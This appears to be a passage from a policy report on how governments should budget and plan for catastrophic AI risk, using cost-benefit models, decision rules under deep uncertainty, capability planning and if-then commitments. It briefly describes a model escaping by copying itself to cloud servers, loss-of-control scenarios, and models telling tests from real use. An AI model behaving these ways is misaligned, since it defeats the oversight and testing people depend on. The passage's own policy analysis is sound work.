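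In the full model, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of output every year for a decade. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

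These budgets look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of that for ten years costs about $88,000. Jones appears to count only one year of this ten-year cost when comparing it with the value of a life. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar buys about 62 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget in the main case is zero.

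*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 result from computer security, by Gordon and Loeb, that supports the same conclusion. They showed that under broad assumptions an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. Jones's main case implies spending nearly 90% of the expected loss.

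The same correction turns the 1.8% from the short formula into a total for the decade, or 0.18% a year, which is still roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. The difference between $50 billion and nothing comes from slightly different assumptions about how well the money works, so neither number is very reliable. Jones's main case also uses a pessimistic estimate of how well the money works. In it, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum, though their spending would also protect against pandemics and nuclear war. The answer also depends on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar would buy about $3 worth of safety before discounting.

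### When safety delays growth and cures

The discussion so far has covered only the monetary cost of averting a catastrophe. If a government slows AI down to make it safer, it also delays whatever good the technology would do. Jones (2023) models this tradeoff in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which society chooses how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration.

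Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. The danger is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while the growth is worth 10%, so society should carry on. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra goods matter less. They should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10 times a year's consumption.

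How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by the same exponent as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. If the exponent is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the exponent is 2, that dollar is worth a quarter as much, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%, and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the danger already costs 12% of consumption and society should not start using AI.

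Economists commonly use an exponent above 1, and with an exponent of 2 even unlimited wealth does not justify much danger. In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. In that version, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only up to 7.1% for infinite consumption, because more goods can improve a life only so much.

If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra goods become less valuable as people get richer, but a cure for cancer and a lower risk of extinction do not, because both keep people alive.

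The strongest argument against delaying AI is that it could save many lives. In Jones's example, AI lowers the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would save 1.7 million Americans a year. A year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to save as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the case against waiting, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. The example also assumes that AI would halve the death rate, and a government might be able to delay the most dangerous models without delaying medical research that uses safer ones.

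Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of such a pause. It also lets the economy grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because society gives up less by waiting. Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and use an exponent of 1.5, which in Jones's model would favour taking more risk than an exponent of 2. Yet they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. These models can rule out some careless arguments, such as the claim that enough growth justifies any risk, but their results differ too much to give a government a limit it could write into law.

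### Paying to avert several catastrophes at once

A country that prepares for AI disasters also has to consider pandemics, terrorism and climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a government can make the wrong decisions if it assesses each of these threats separately, even if it gets every cost and benefit right.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known date unless society prevents them. If there were only one, people would give up as much as 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. With the other also coming, they would give up 40% to avert just one, because they expect to be poorer and will have greater need of whatever they can save. To avert both they would give up 60%, which is less than twice 40%, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

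Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Considered separately, each is worth averting, because 40% is more than 35%. But once people have paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, and it still costs 35%. They do best by averting only one, though averting both is still better than averting neither.

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a major virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With an exponent of 2, the benefit of averting each one exceeded the cost, yet the best plan left out climate change and earthquakes. With an exponent of 4, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes, the best plan included climate change but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call the estimates speculative, and they did not include AI.

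The effect matters only when the projects are very numerous or large compared with the economy. A government that planned to spend 5% of national output on AI safety would have to consider its spending on pandemics and climate change too. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about 0.14% of American output a year, so officials can judge it by itself.

### What governments spend

Judging from public budgets, spending on AI safety is far below any of these amounts. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year, or £240 million over the four years to 2029/30. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, that money is part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which also includes up to £500 million for a unit to build up Britain's own AI industry. Greenberg reported for the news site Digit that the country's main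 research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, nearly seven times the institute's budget.

The American figures are less complete. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research in 2023. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the federal centre for AI standards in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A month later the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Protecting the country's lead also costs money. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau that controls exports of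 advanced technology, although AI chips are only part of its work.

These comparisons make governments look less prepared than they are. Vaccine research, hospital backups and cyber defence would help in an AI disaster, but they are counted under other headings, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on AI. A total for AI safety should also include part of the further £500 million that Burnham's government announced.

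Even so, spending on this scale is easy to justify. If Britain valued a life at only £2 million, the institute's £240 million would pay for itself by saving 120 lives on average. For a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the population, that means lowering the chance of it happening by about 1 in 57,000. Growiec and Prettner call the world's underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", and they may be right. But the next £240 million might not buy as much as the first, because the institute would have to find another hundred or more specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

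## Choosing a plan when nobody agrees on the odds

Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and informed people's estimates for an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Governments have to decide anyway. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for choosing a plan without agreed odds, and planners in defence and water supply have turned some of these rules into working methods. In August 2026 a small research team tried one of the methods on AI.

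### Risk and deep uncertainty

A casino owner doesn't know where a roulette ball will land, but knows the odds exactly. Economists call this risk. In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each argued that people must make many decisions without knowing the odds, according to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters, and his examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

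In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. AI policy has all three problems. Forecasters remain far apart on the odds even after weeks of hearing each other's arguments. Experts also disagree about how things work, such as whether more capable models will be harder to control and whether a lead of a few months would give a country a lasting advantage. Two ministers who agreed on all the facts could still differ about how much growth to give up for safety.

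Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out odds from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty. A minister who presses an official for a probability will get one, but the country shouldn't rely on it just because the official produced it.

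Friedman's point is still useful to planners. Because any choice of plan implies a view of the odds, they can start with a plan and often work out how likely a disaster would have to be for it to make sense. Sunstein himself thinks that total uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can often put a probability within a range, for example between 1% and 5%, which is sometimes enough to choose a plan.

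### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government has three possible plans. It can put everything into leading in AI capabilities, develop AI at full speed while diverting some money and staff to preparedness, or hold its developers back while it prepares. The table scores each plan in three possible futures, from 0 for ruin to 100 for the best possible result. The scores are invented only to show how the rules work.

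| Plan | Mild danger | Severe danger | Rival poised to overtake | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead only | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Lead and prepare | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 20 |
| Slow down and prepare | 70 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

A government that follows the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, picks the plan whose lowest possible score is highest. The lowest possible score is 0 for "lead only", 20 for "slow down and prepare" and 60 for "lead and prepare", so the government picks "lead and prepare".

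The least-regret rule compares each plan with what the government would have wished it had done. Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future:

regret = best score in that future − this plan's score

If the danger proves severe, the best score is 80, so "lead only" has a regret of 80 and "lead and prepare" has a regret of 20. If a rival is about to overtake, the best score is 90, and slowing down has a regret of 70. The government finds the largest regret for each plan and picks the plan with the smallest one, which is again "lead and prepare".

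Expected value, the average score weighted by the odds, does require a probability. Compared with "lead only", "lead and prepare" loses 5 points if the danger is not severe, whether or not a rival is close. It gains 60 points if the danger is severe. If p is the chance of severe danger, the two plans are equally good when

60 × p = 5 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 5/65, or about 7.7%. Above that, "lead and prepare" is better. It is also better than slowing down unless the chance of severe danger is above 56%, and that threshold is higher if a rival might be close. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% could therefore support the same plan.

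A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would not join the others in supporting preparation if it meant giving up five points. But if it meant giving up only half a point, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.8%, so the sceptic should agree too. This makes low-regret measures attractive, since they give up little if the danger proves small and help a lot if it proves large.

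Suppose preparation works badly while AI develops at full speed, so that "lead and prepare" scores only 15 in severe danger instead of 60. Its worst score is now lower than the 20 for slowing down, so a government following the worst-case rule slows down. Its largest regret rises to 65, still below 70, so a government following the least-regret rule still leads and prepares. On expected value, "lead and prepare" now beats "lead only" when the probability of severe danger is above 25%. If no rival is close, slowing down becomes the best plan at about 28%, so "lead and prepare" suits only people whose estimates fall between 25% and about 28%.

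The two rules lead to different choices only when this score is between 10 and 20. Above 20 both favour leading and preparing, and below 10 both favour slowing down. It is therefore more important for a government to know whether preparation works while AI development continues at full speed than to choose between the rules. Some preparation, such as backup power for hospitals, clearly does, but other measures could easily fall behind. For example, a test for dangerous capabilities that takes a year to design may be little use if developers release several new models in the meantime. Unlike with the odds, officials can learn something about this by running exercises and timing their own responses.

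### Faults in the rules

The worst-case rule can lead to absurdly cautious decisions. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. If nobody can say which is more likely, a regulator who follows the rule bans the technology. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, concludes that decisions based on this rule are often too conservative.

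A stranger fault of the least-regret rule is that adding a plan the government will reject can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose a fourth plan, to halt AI development, is added to the version of the table in which "lead and prepare" scores 15 in severe danger. The halt scores 10 if the danger is mild, 100 if it is severe and 0 if a rival is close. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But adding it raises the best available score in severe danger from 80 to 100, which raises the largest regret of "lead and prepare" from 65 to 85. Slowing down still has a largest regret of 70, so it now wins, and a campaigner who wanted a slowdown could therefore get one by proposing a halt.

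Lempert and colleagues list other problems with the rule. It gives a view the same weight whether one person or a million people hold it, and participants can change the outcome by lying about the weight they give to different futures. They still use regret to measure how far a plan can fall short, but they do not use the rule to choose a plan.

Officials could also treat every future as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because having no reason to think one future more likely than another is not evidence that they are equally likely. On the original scores, this method favors "lead and prepare", which averages 80, compared with 63 for "lead only" and 57 for slowing down. The result also depends on how officials divide up the futures. If they split "severe danger" into a cyberattack and a loss of control, the combined weight of the two rises from a third to a half without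 any change in the actual risk.

### Precaution when every option is dangerous

Laws and treaties often apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers. Under its strong form, people who create a possible risk must show that it is acceptable, and governments should regulate even when nobody has shown that serious harm is likely. For AI, this seems to favour holding back new models until their developers can prove them safe.

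*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. This objection applies well to AI. Racing ahead might lead to a loss of control, while slowing down might let a hostile or less careful country take the lead and would delay medical treatments. Even preparation has dangers, since a government that can order any data centre to shut down could use that power against its political opponents.

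Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. Sunstein's 2024 article describes the version that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006. Gardiner starts with a choice between an option that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second seems sensible.

Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argues that people should avoid the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which excludes the one-in-a-trillion dangers of Pascal's mugging. This requirement also partly answers the charge of paralysis, because a remote danger on one side no longer cancels a serious one on the other.

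Planning for the worst case does not fully settle what to do about AI, because both slowing down and racing ahead could plausibly end in disaster. A defender of slowing down can say that losing a technological lead is bad but a country can recover from it, while nobody recovers from extinction. That is a strong reply to someone who fears only slower growth, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a hostile state with much better AI could dominate its rivals permanently.

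The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. People care a great deal about those benefits, so Gardiner's principle does not support stopping AI. It does support "lead and prepare" over "lead only", because preparing gives up just 5 points to avoid ruin.

Sunstein would call that conclusion trivial, since under almost any rule, people should remove a terrible danger when doing so costs little. But governments often fail to take even cheap precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which defended special precautions against catastrophes, Sunstein wrote that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits would come much later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he also argued that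 when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. A government does something similar when it obtains the legal power to halt a dangerous model, even if it doesn't use that power.

People who make precautionary arguments should be careful, given how earlier ones have fared. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. Strict rules on modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food, and those who apply the principle can easily overlook that kind of harm.

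Sunstein proposes that officials who lack probabilities ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the country would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often give rough answers to both questions. The answers support building stockpiles and hospital backups. Whether they support a long pause in AI development depends on how close the rival is and what it would do with a lead.

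### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

A real government has far more than three plans and three futures to consider. Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, uses computers to handle them. It aims for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is the best in none.

Analysts begin by asking the people involved what actions they could take, which uncertainties they cannot control and how they would judge success. They then build a computer model that connects the answers. The model only has to calculate how a given plan would turn out under a given set of assumptions, not predict the future.

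Next, the analysts run each plan through hundreds to millions of futures and calculate its regret in each. They calculate regret separately for each measure of success, so that people with different values can judge each plan by their own standards. Then they search for the futures in which the most promising plan fails. This search is the main difference from ordinary forecasting, in which analysts choose the most likely future and look for the plan that suits it best.

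Once analysts know how a plan fails, they revise it and run the tests again. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model of economic growth and pollution over the 21st century. Every fixed policy they tried did badly in some futures. They then tried setting environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusting policy each year to meet them. Later, they also let governments relax the targets if the cost rose too high. This last plan did well on all four of their measures of success across a wide range of futures. They also tested it against surprises that they had asked colleagues to invent to try to break it. It still did badly in a few futures, and the final step was to describe the bet a government would make by ignoring them.

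Lima, the capital of Peru, used the method for a real decision. The city lies in a desert and had about 9.8 million people. Its water company, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and treatment plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015), a World Bank study, tested the projects in 300 futures. Demand for water in 2040 ranged from slightly below its current level to about double, and river flows from much lower than in the past to much higher. The company wanted to meet at least 90% of demand in 90% of months.

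Without new projects, the city would miss this target if demand rose by more than about 8%, and the company expected a rise of over 30%. Building all the projects would meet the target in many futures but not all. Ten of them did just as well as the full set and needed 25% less investment, a saving of over $600 million. One of the reservoirs left out would have reduced the city's supply in dry futures, because it competed with a better project for the same river's water.

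Three projects, costing $794 million, were part of the best plan in every set of conditions where the target was achievable. Kalra and colleagues advised the company to build those at once and decide on the others later, after seeing how demand and river flows changed and whether two politically difficult projects could go ahead. In some futures, with high demand or dry rivers, no combination of the projects would meet the target, and the company would also have to reduce leaks, reuse water or persuade people to use less. Knowing this in advance was probably as useful as the money saved.

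Kalra and colleagues also credit the study with helping SEDAPAL win support from its regulators, but they carried out the study themselves, and nobody can check before 2040 whether the plan provides enough water. Some of the saving may have come simply from having a computer model of the whole water system, which SEDAPAL had never had before. The company did find the approach worth extending. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) applied similar methods to SEDAPAL's drought plan.

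Military planners have used the method too. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016), Lempert, Warren and colleagues applied it to the mix of munitions the United States should buy and found one strategy that held up across a wide range of futures.

The method cannot prove that one plan is always better than another. Lempert and colleagues warn that its results are only as good as the range of futures the analysts try, and that leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one. This is a serious problem for AI because nobody can model how AI research speeds up, how a rival government reacts, or how an escaped model behaves as well as engineers can model how a reservoir fills. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that cope with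 nearly all of them. A computer could produce the scenarios quickly, but if they all rested on the same few assumptions, a government would learn little more from thousands of them than from ten.

A government can adopt the aim without running the simulation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and should keep as many options open as possible. They advise against concentrating on winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, or trying to restrict its pace.

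### Planning by capability

Officials can also plan without a model by using capability-based planning. They imagine a wide range of emergencies, list the tasks each would require, and build the abilities that would be useful in many of those emergencies. American defence planners adopted this approach in the early 2000s, when they could no longer be sure which enemy they would face.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to make the cloud company shut the model down. They don't need to know whether the chance of such an escape is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

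The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has used this approach for domestic disasters. Its 2007 Target Capabilities List set out what the country should be able to do, based on 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the main dangers had changed. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment also tests what the government can do, but neither country has a set of AI scenarios for assessing its capabilities.

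Mengesha and colleagues collected nearly 30 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. To avoid FEMA's mistake, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each group and looked for scenarios with every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had access to the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

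They then listed 65 response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment by cutting off access to it. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, about a capability: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores, from one to three, how well the capability would work and how much it would harm others.

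A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The team tried five rules. Under each rule, it ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they met the rule's conditions.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
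| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Coordination ranked first under most decision rules. The two leading capabilities were mobilizing the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government could start building both before deciding how much risk to accept. They suggest choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators, neither of which costs much.

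The agreement between the rules is less impressive than it looks, because four of the five include the same test, that a capability should help at least partly. Coordination does well on that test because it helps a little in almost any crisis. When only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination is a sensible place to start, but a well-coordinated government that cannot shut anything down may be unable to stop the disaster.

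The results for loss of control are more worrying. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, all at once, while biological scenarios required few. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. Governments would also find it harder to improvise. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the response required something a government could not put together in time. For cyberattacks the figure was 36%, because existing institutions could handle more of the response.

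These figures come from a very small trial. Team members rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. Only seven scenarios threatened human survival, so the worst-case ranking rests on little evidence. Having several experts rate everything would take thousands of judgements. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the specific ranking is tentative.

Other limits would remain even with more raters. The ratings do not include what a capability costs to build, so a finance ministry could not turn them directly into a budget. They cover what a government would need, but not what any particular government already has or when it should act. The method also still depends partly on forecasting. The team compared its scenarios with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds,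 but only about 14% of the scenarios could happen in the one where AI advances slowly. Someone who expects slow progress would have chosen different scenarios and might have ended up with a different list.

If the loss-of-control result holds up in a larger trial, it would help to settle how well governments can prepare while AI development continues at full speed. Each capability a government gains against cyberattacks and pandemics adds to what hospitals, police and security agencies can already do, so the government can prepare gradually while its companies keep developing AI. But a government with ten of the 12 capabilities it needs against loss of control might do little better than one with none. The case for slowing down is therefore stronger for models that might escape their operators than for models that might help hackers, at least until the government has all 12.

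## Acting early, waiting for evidence and setting triggers

A government that cannot yet contain an escaped model can start building the means to do so now or wait until the danger is clearer. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of choice the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

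Early rules can go out of date within a year or two. In 2025, a growing share of AI progress came from techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run, so a rule based only on the size of that run would have missed much of the improvement. But waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

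### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can undervalue waiting when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide for officials, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. Suppose the farmland would be worth 120. The forest might be worth 200 or only 20, with equal odds, so on average it is worth 110. A government that has to decide today should clear it. But if scientists will soon know the forest's true value, the government can wait, keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20. Waiting is then worth 160 on average, 40 more than clearing the forest today, and that difference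 is the option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) stresses that the option is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn something.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but a developer that holds them back for a few months of testing can still publish them later. The value of keeping that choice open favours caution about publishing.

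Irreversibility does not always favour caution, because inaction can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where a government that acts early spends money it can't recover, but one that waits allows damage it can't reverse. In AI, nobody can undo a catastrophe, and a country that pauses may never regain its lead. The case for a delay therefore depends on what people would learn from it and how much of the lead the country would lose. A country could learn a lot from a three-month delay for testing and lose little of its lead, while in a pause of several years with no research programme it might lose the lead and learn almost nothing.

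Option value can also be a minor consideration. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than valuing the forests correctly. If officials misjudge the size of an AI risk by a factor of ten, a careful calculation of the value of waiting will probably not make up for the error.

### When waiting is cheaper

Suppose a government is considering a response capability, such as the legal power and technical means to make data centres stop a running model. Building it now costs 10. If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the capability is needed. In that case it pays 15 for a rushed version, which has a 50% chance of coming too late. If it does come too late, the government loses another 200.

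If the need appears, waiting costs 15 plus half of 200, or 115 on average. With p as the chance that the need appears, waiting is cheaper only if

115 × p < 10

which means that p must be below about 8.7%. The threshold depends heavily on how likely the government is to be too late.

| Chance of being too late | Average cost of waiting if the need appears | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of need is below |
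|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 67% |
| 10% | 35 | 29% |
| 25% | 65 | 15% |
| 50% | 115 | 8.7% |
| 75% | 165 | 6.1% |
| 90% | 195 | 5.1% |

A government can wait if it is certain it can have a capability ready in time, even if it will probably need it. With a 10% chance of being late, the probability of need that justifies acting early falls by more than half. This threshold changes much less once the chance of being late is above 50%, so officials who know they would probably be late don't need to estimate the exact probability.

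The example assumes that a capability built now will work when the government needs it. If it would fail a quarter of the time, perhaps because AI had changed by then, the 8.7% figure rises to about 15%. If it would fail half the time, the figure rises to 67%, because the early version is then no more reliable than the rushed one. This risk of failure is the strongest reason to wait, and it applies more to a detailed technical system than to a general legal power or a trained team.

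A good warning can make waiting cheaper than building now. If there is a 20% chance that the capability will be needed, building now costs 10 and waiting costs 23 on average. But if a warning always came early enough for the government to build the capability in time, waiting would cost only 3. The government could then spend up to 7 on monitoring without doing worse than if it had built at once. If the warning sometimes came too late, waiting would still be cheaper, excluding the cost of monitoring, as long as this happened less than 17.5% of the time.

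### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners have built strategies around such warnings. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which a government takes a few steps now and prepares others for later. It monitors signposts, such as the sea level, and sets triggers, the values at which it will take the next step. Every measure has a "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting its goal, and this comes sooner in some futures than in others. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one sequence to another. They need only rough dates, for example that a sea wall will probably last 50 years and at least 40.

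The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, shows how this works. The gates close against storm tides and very high ordinary tides. As the sea rises they have to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes them less reliable. The number of closures is therefore a signpost. Brand and Haigh, who describe a tool for projecting closures, put the limit at an average of 50 a year. To stay within it, the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, plans to raise the river walls upstream so it can leave the gates open on higher tides.

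Raising flood walls will eventually not be enough. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will stop giving the required protection against storm tides in about 2070. The agency is considering seven options, including an upgrade and several kinds of new barrier. It must choose by 2040 because design and construction take many years. Until then, it needs rights to the land for every option, even though it will not build them all.

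Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to set such a deadline. Planners estimate when the sea will reach the level at which they need a new measure, then subtract the time it takes to plan and build it. Because the estimate is uncertain, they use an early date from the plausible range. A government also needs time to make up its mind, so a warning is useful only if

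warning time > time to decide + time to build

where warning time is the gap between the warning and the moment when the old measure fails.

The planners' first estimates were too optimistic. In 2023 they moved the date for choosing a new barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, and the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* also raises the estimated time needed to plan the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The agency could make these corrections because it updates the plan every ten years and started early enough to have decades left. No one yet knows whether the plan will protect London from flooding, and Haasnoot and colleagues accept that no short-term result can prove a planning method works.

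AI planners would have far less time. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. Suppose a dangerous skill also tripled every year, and a government needed one year to pass a law and then another to set up a way of shutting models down. It would have to start when models had only a ninth of the dangerous level of skill. The models would look harmless then, and ministers would struggle to justify spending money or holding back a successful industry. If the skill appeared suddenly, even that trigger would be too late.

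### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed applying triggers to AI, which he called if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model's weights. People who disagree about when a model will reach that point, or whether one ever will, can still agree on what should happen if one does. Mengesha and colleagues say such commitments "partially escape" the need for prediction. Someone still has to guess which capabilities are dangerous and how long the safeguards will take to build.

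*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the first international efforts to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies. Nine contained capability thresholds and conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promises to withhold a dangerous model from the public but not to stop developing it. That could be adequate protection against misuse by customers, but not against a model that escapes before release.

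The thresholds also differ. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold. It dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 but still tests for the capability.

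Anthropic's February revision also made a slowdown depend partly on what its rivals were doing. The argument is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Google DeepMind likewise says its framework will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to what is already available elsewhere. These positions are reasonable for a single company, but together they weaken the triggers. If every company will slow down only when the others do, all of them may cross a threshold and carry on. And if each compares its new model with its rivals' latest releases, every release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

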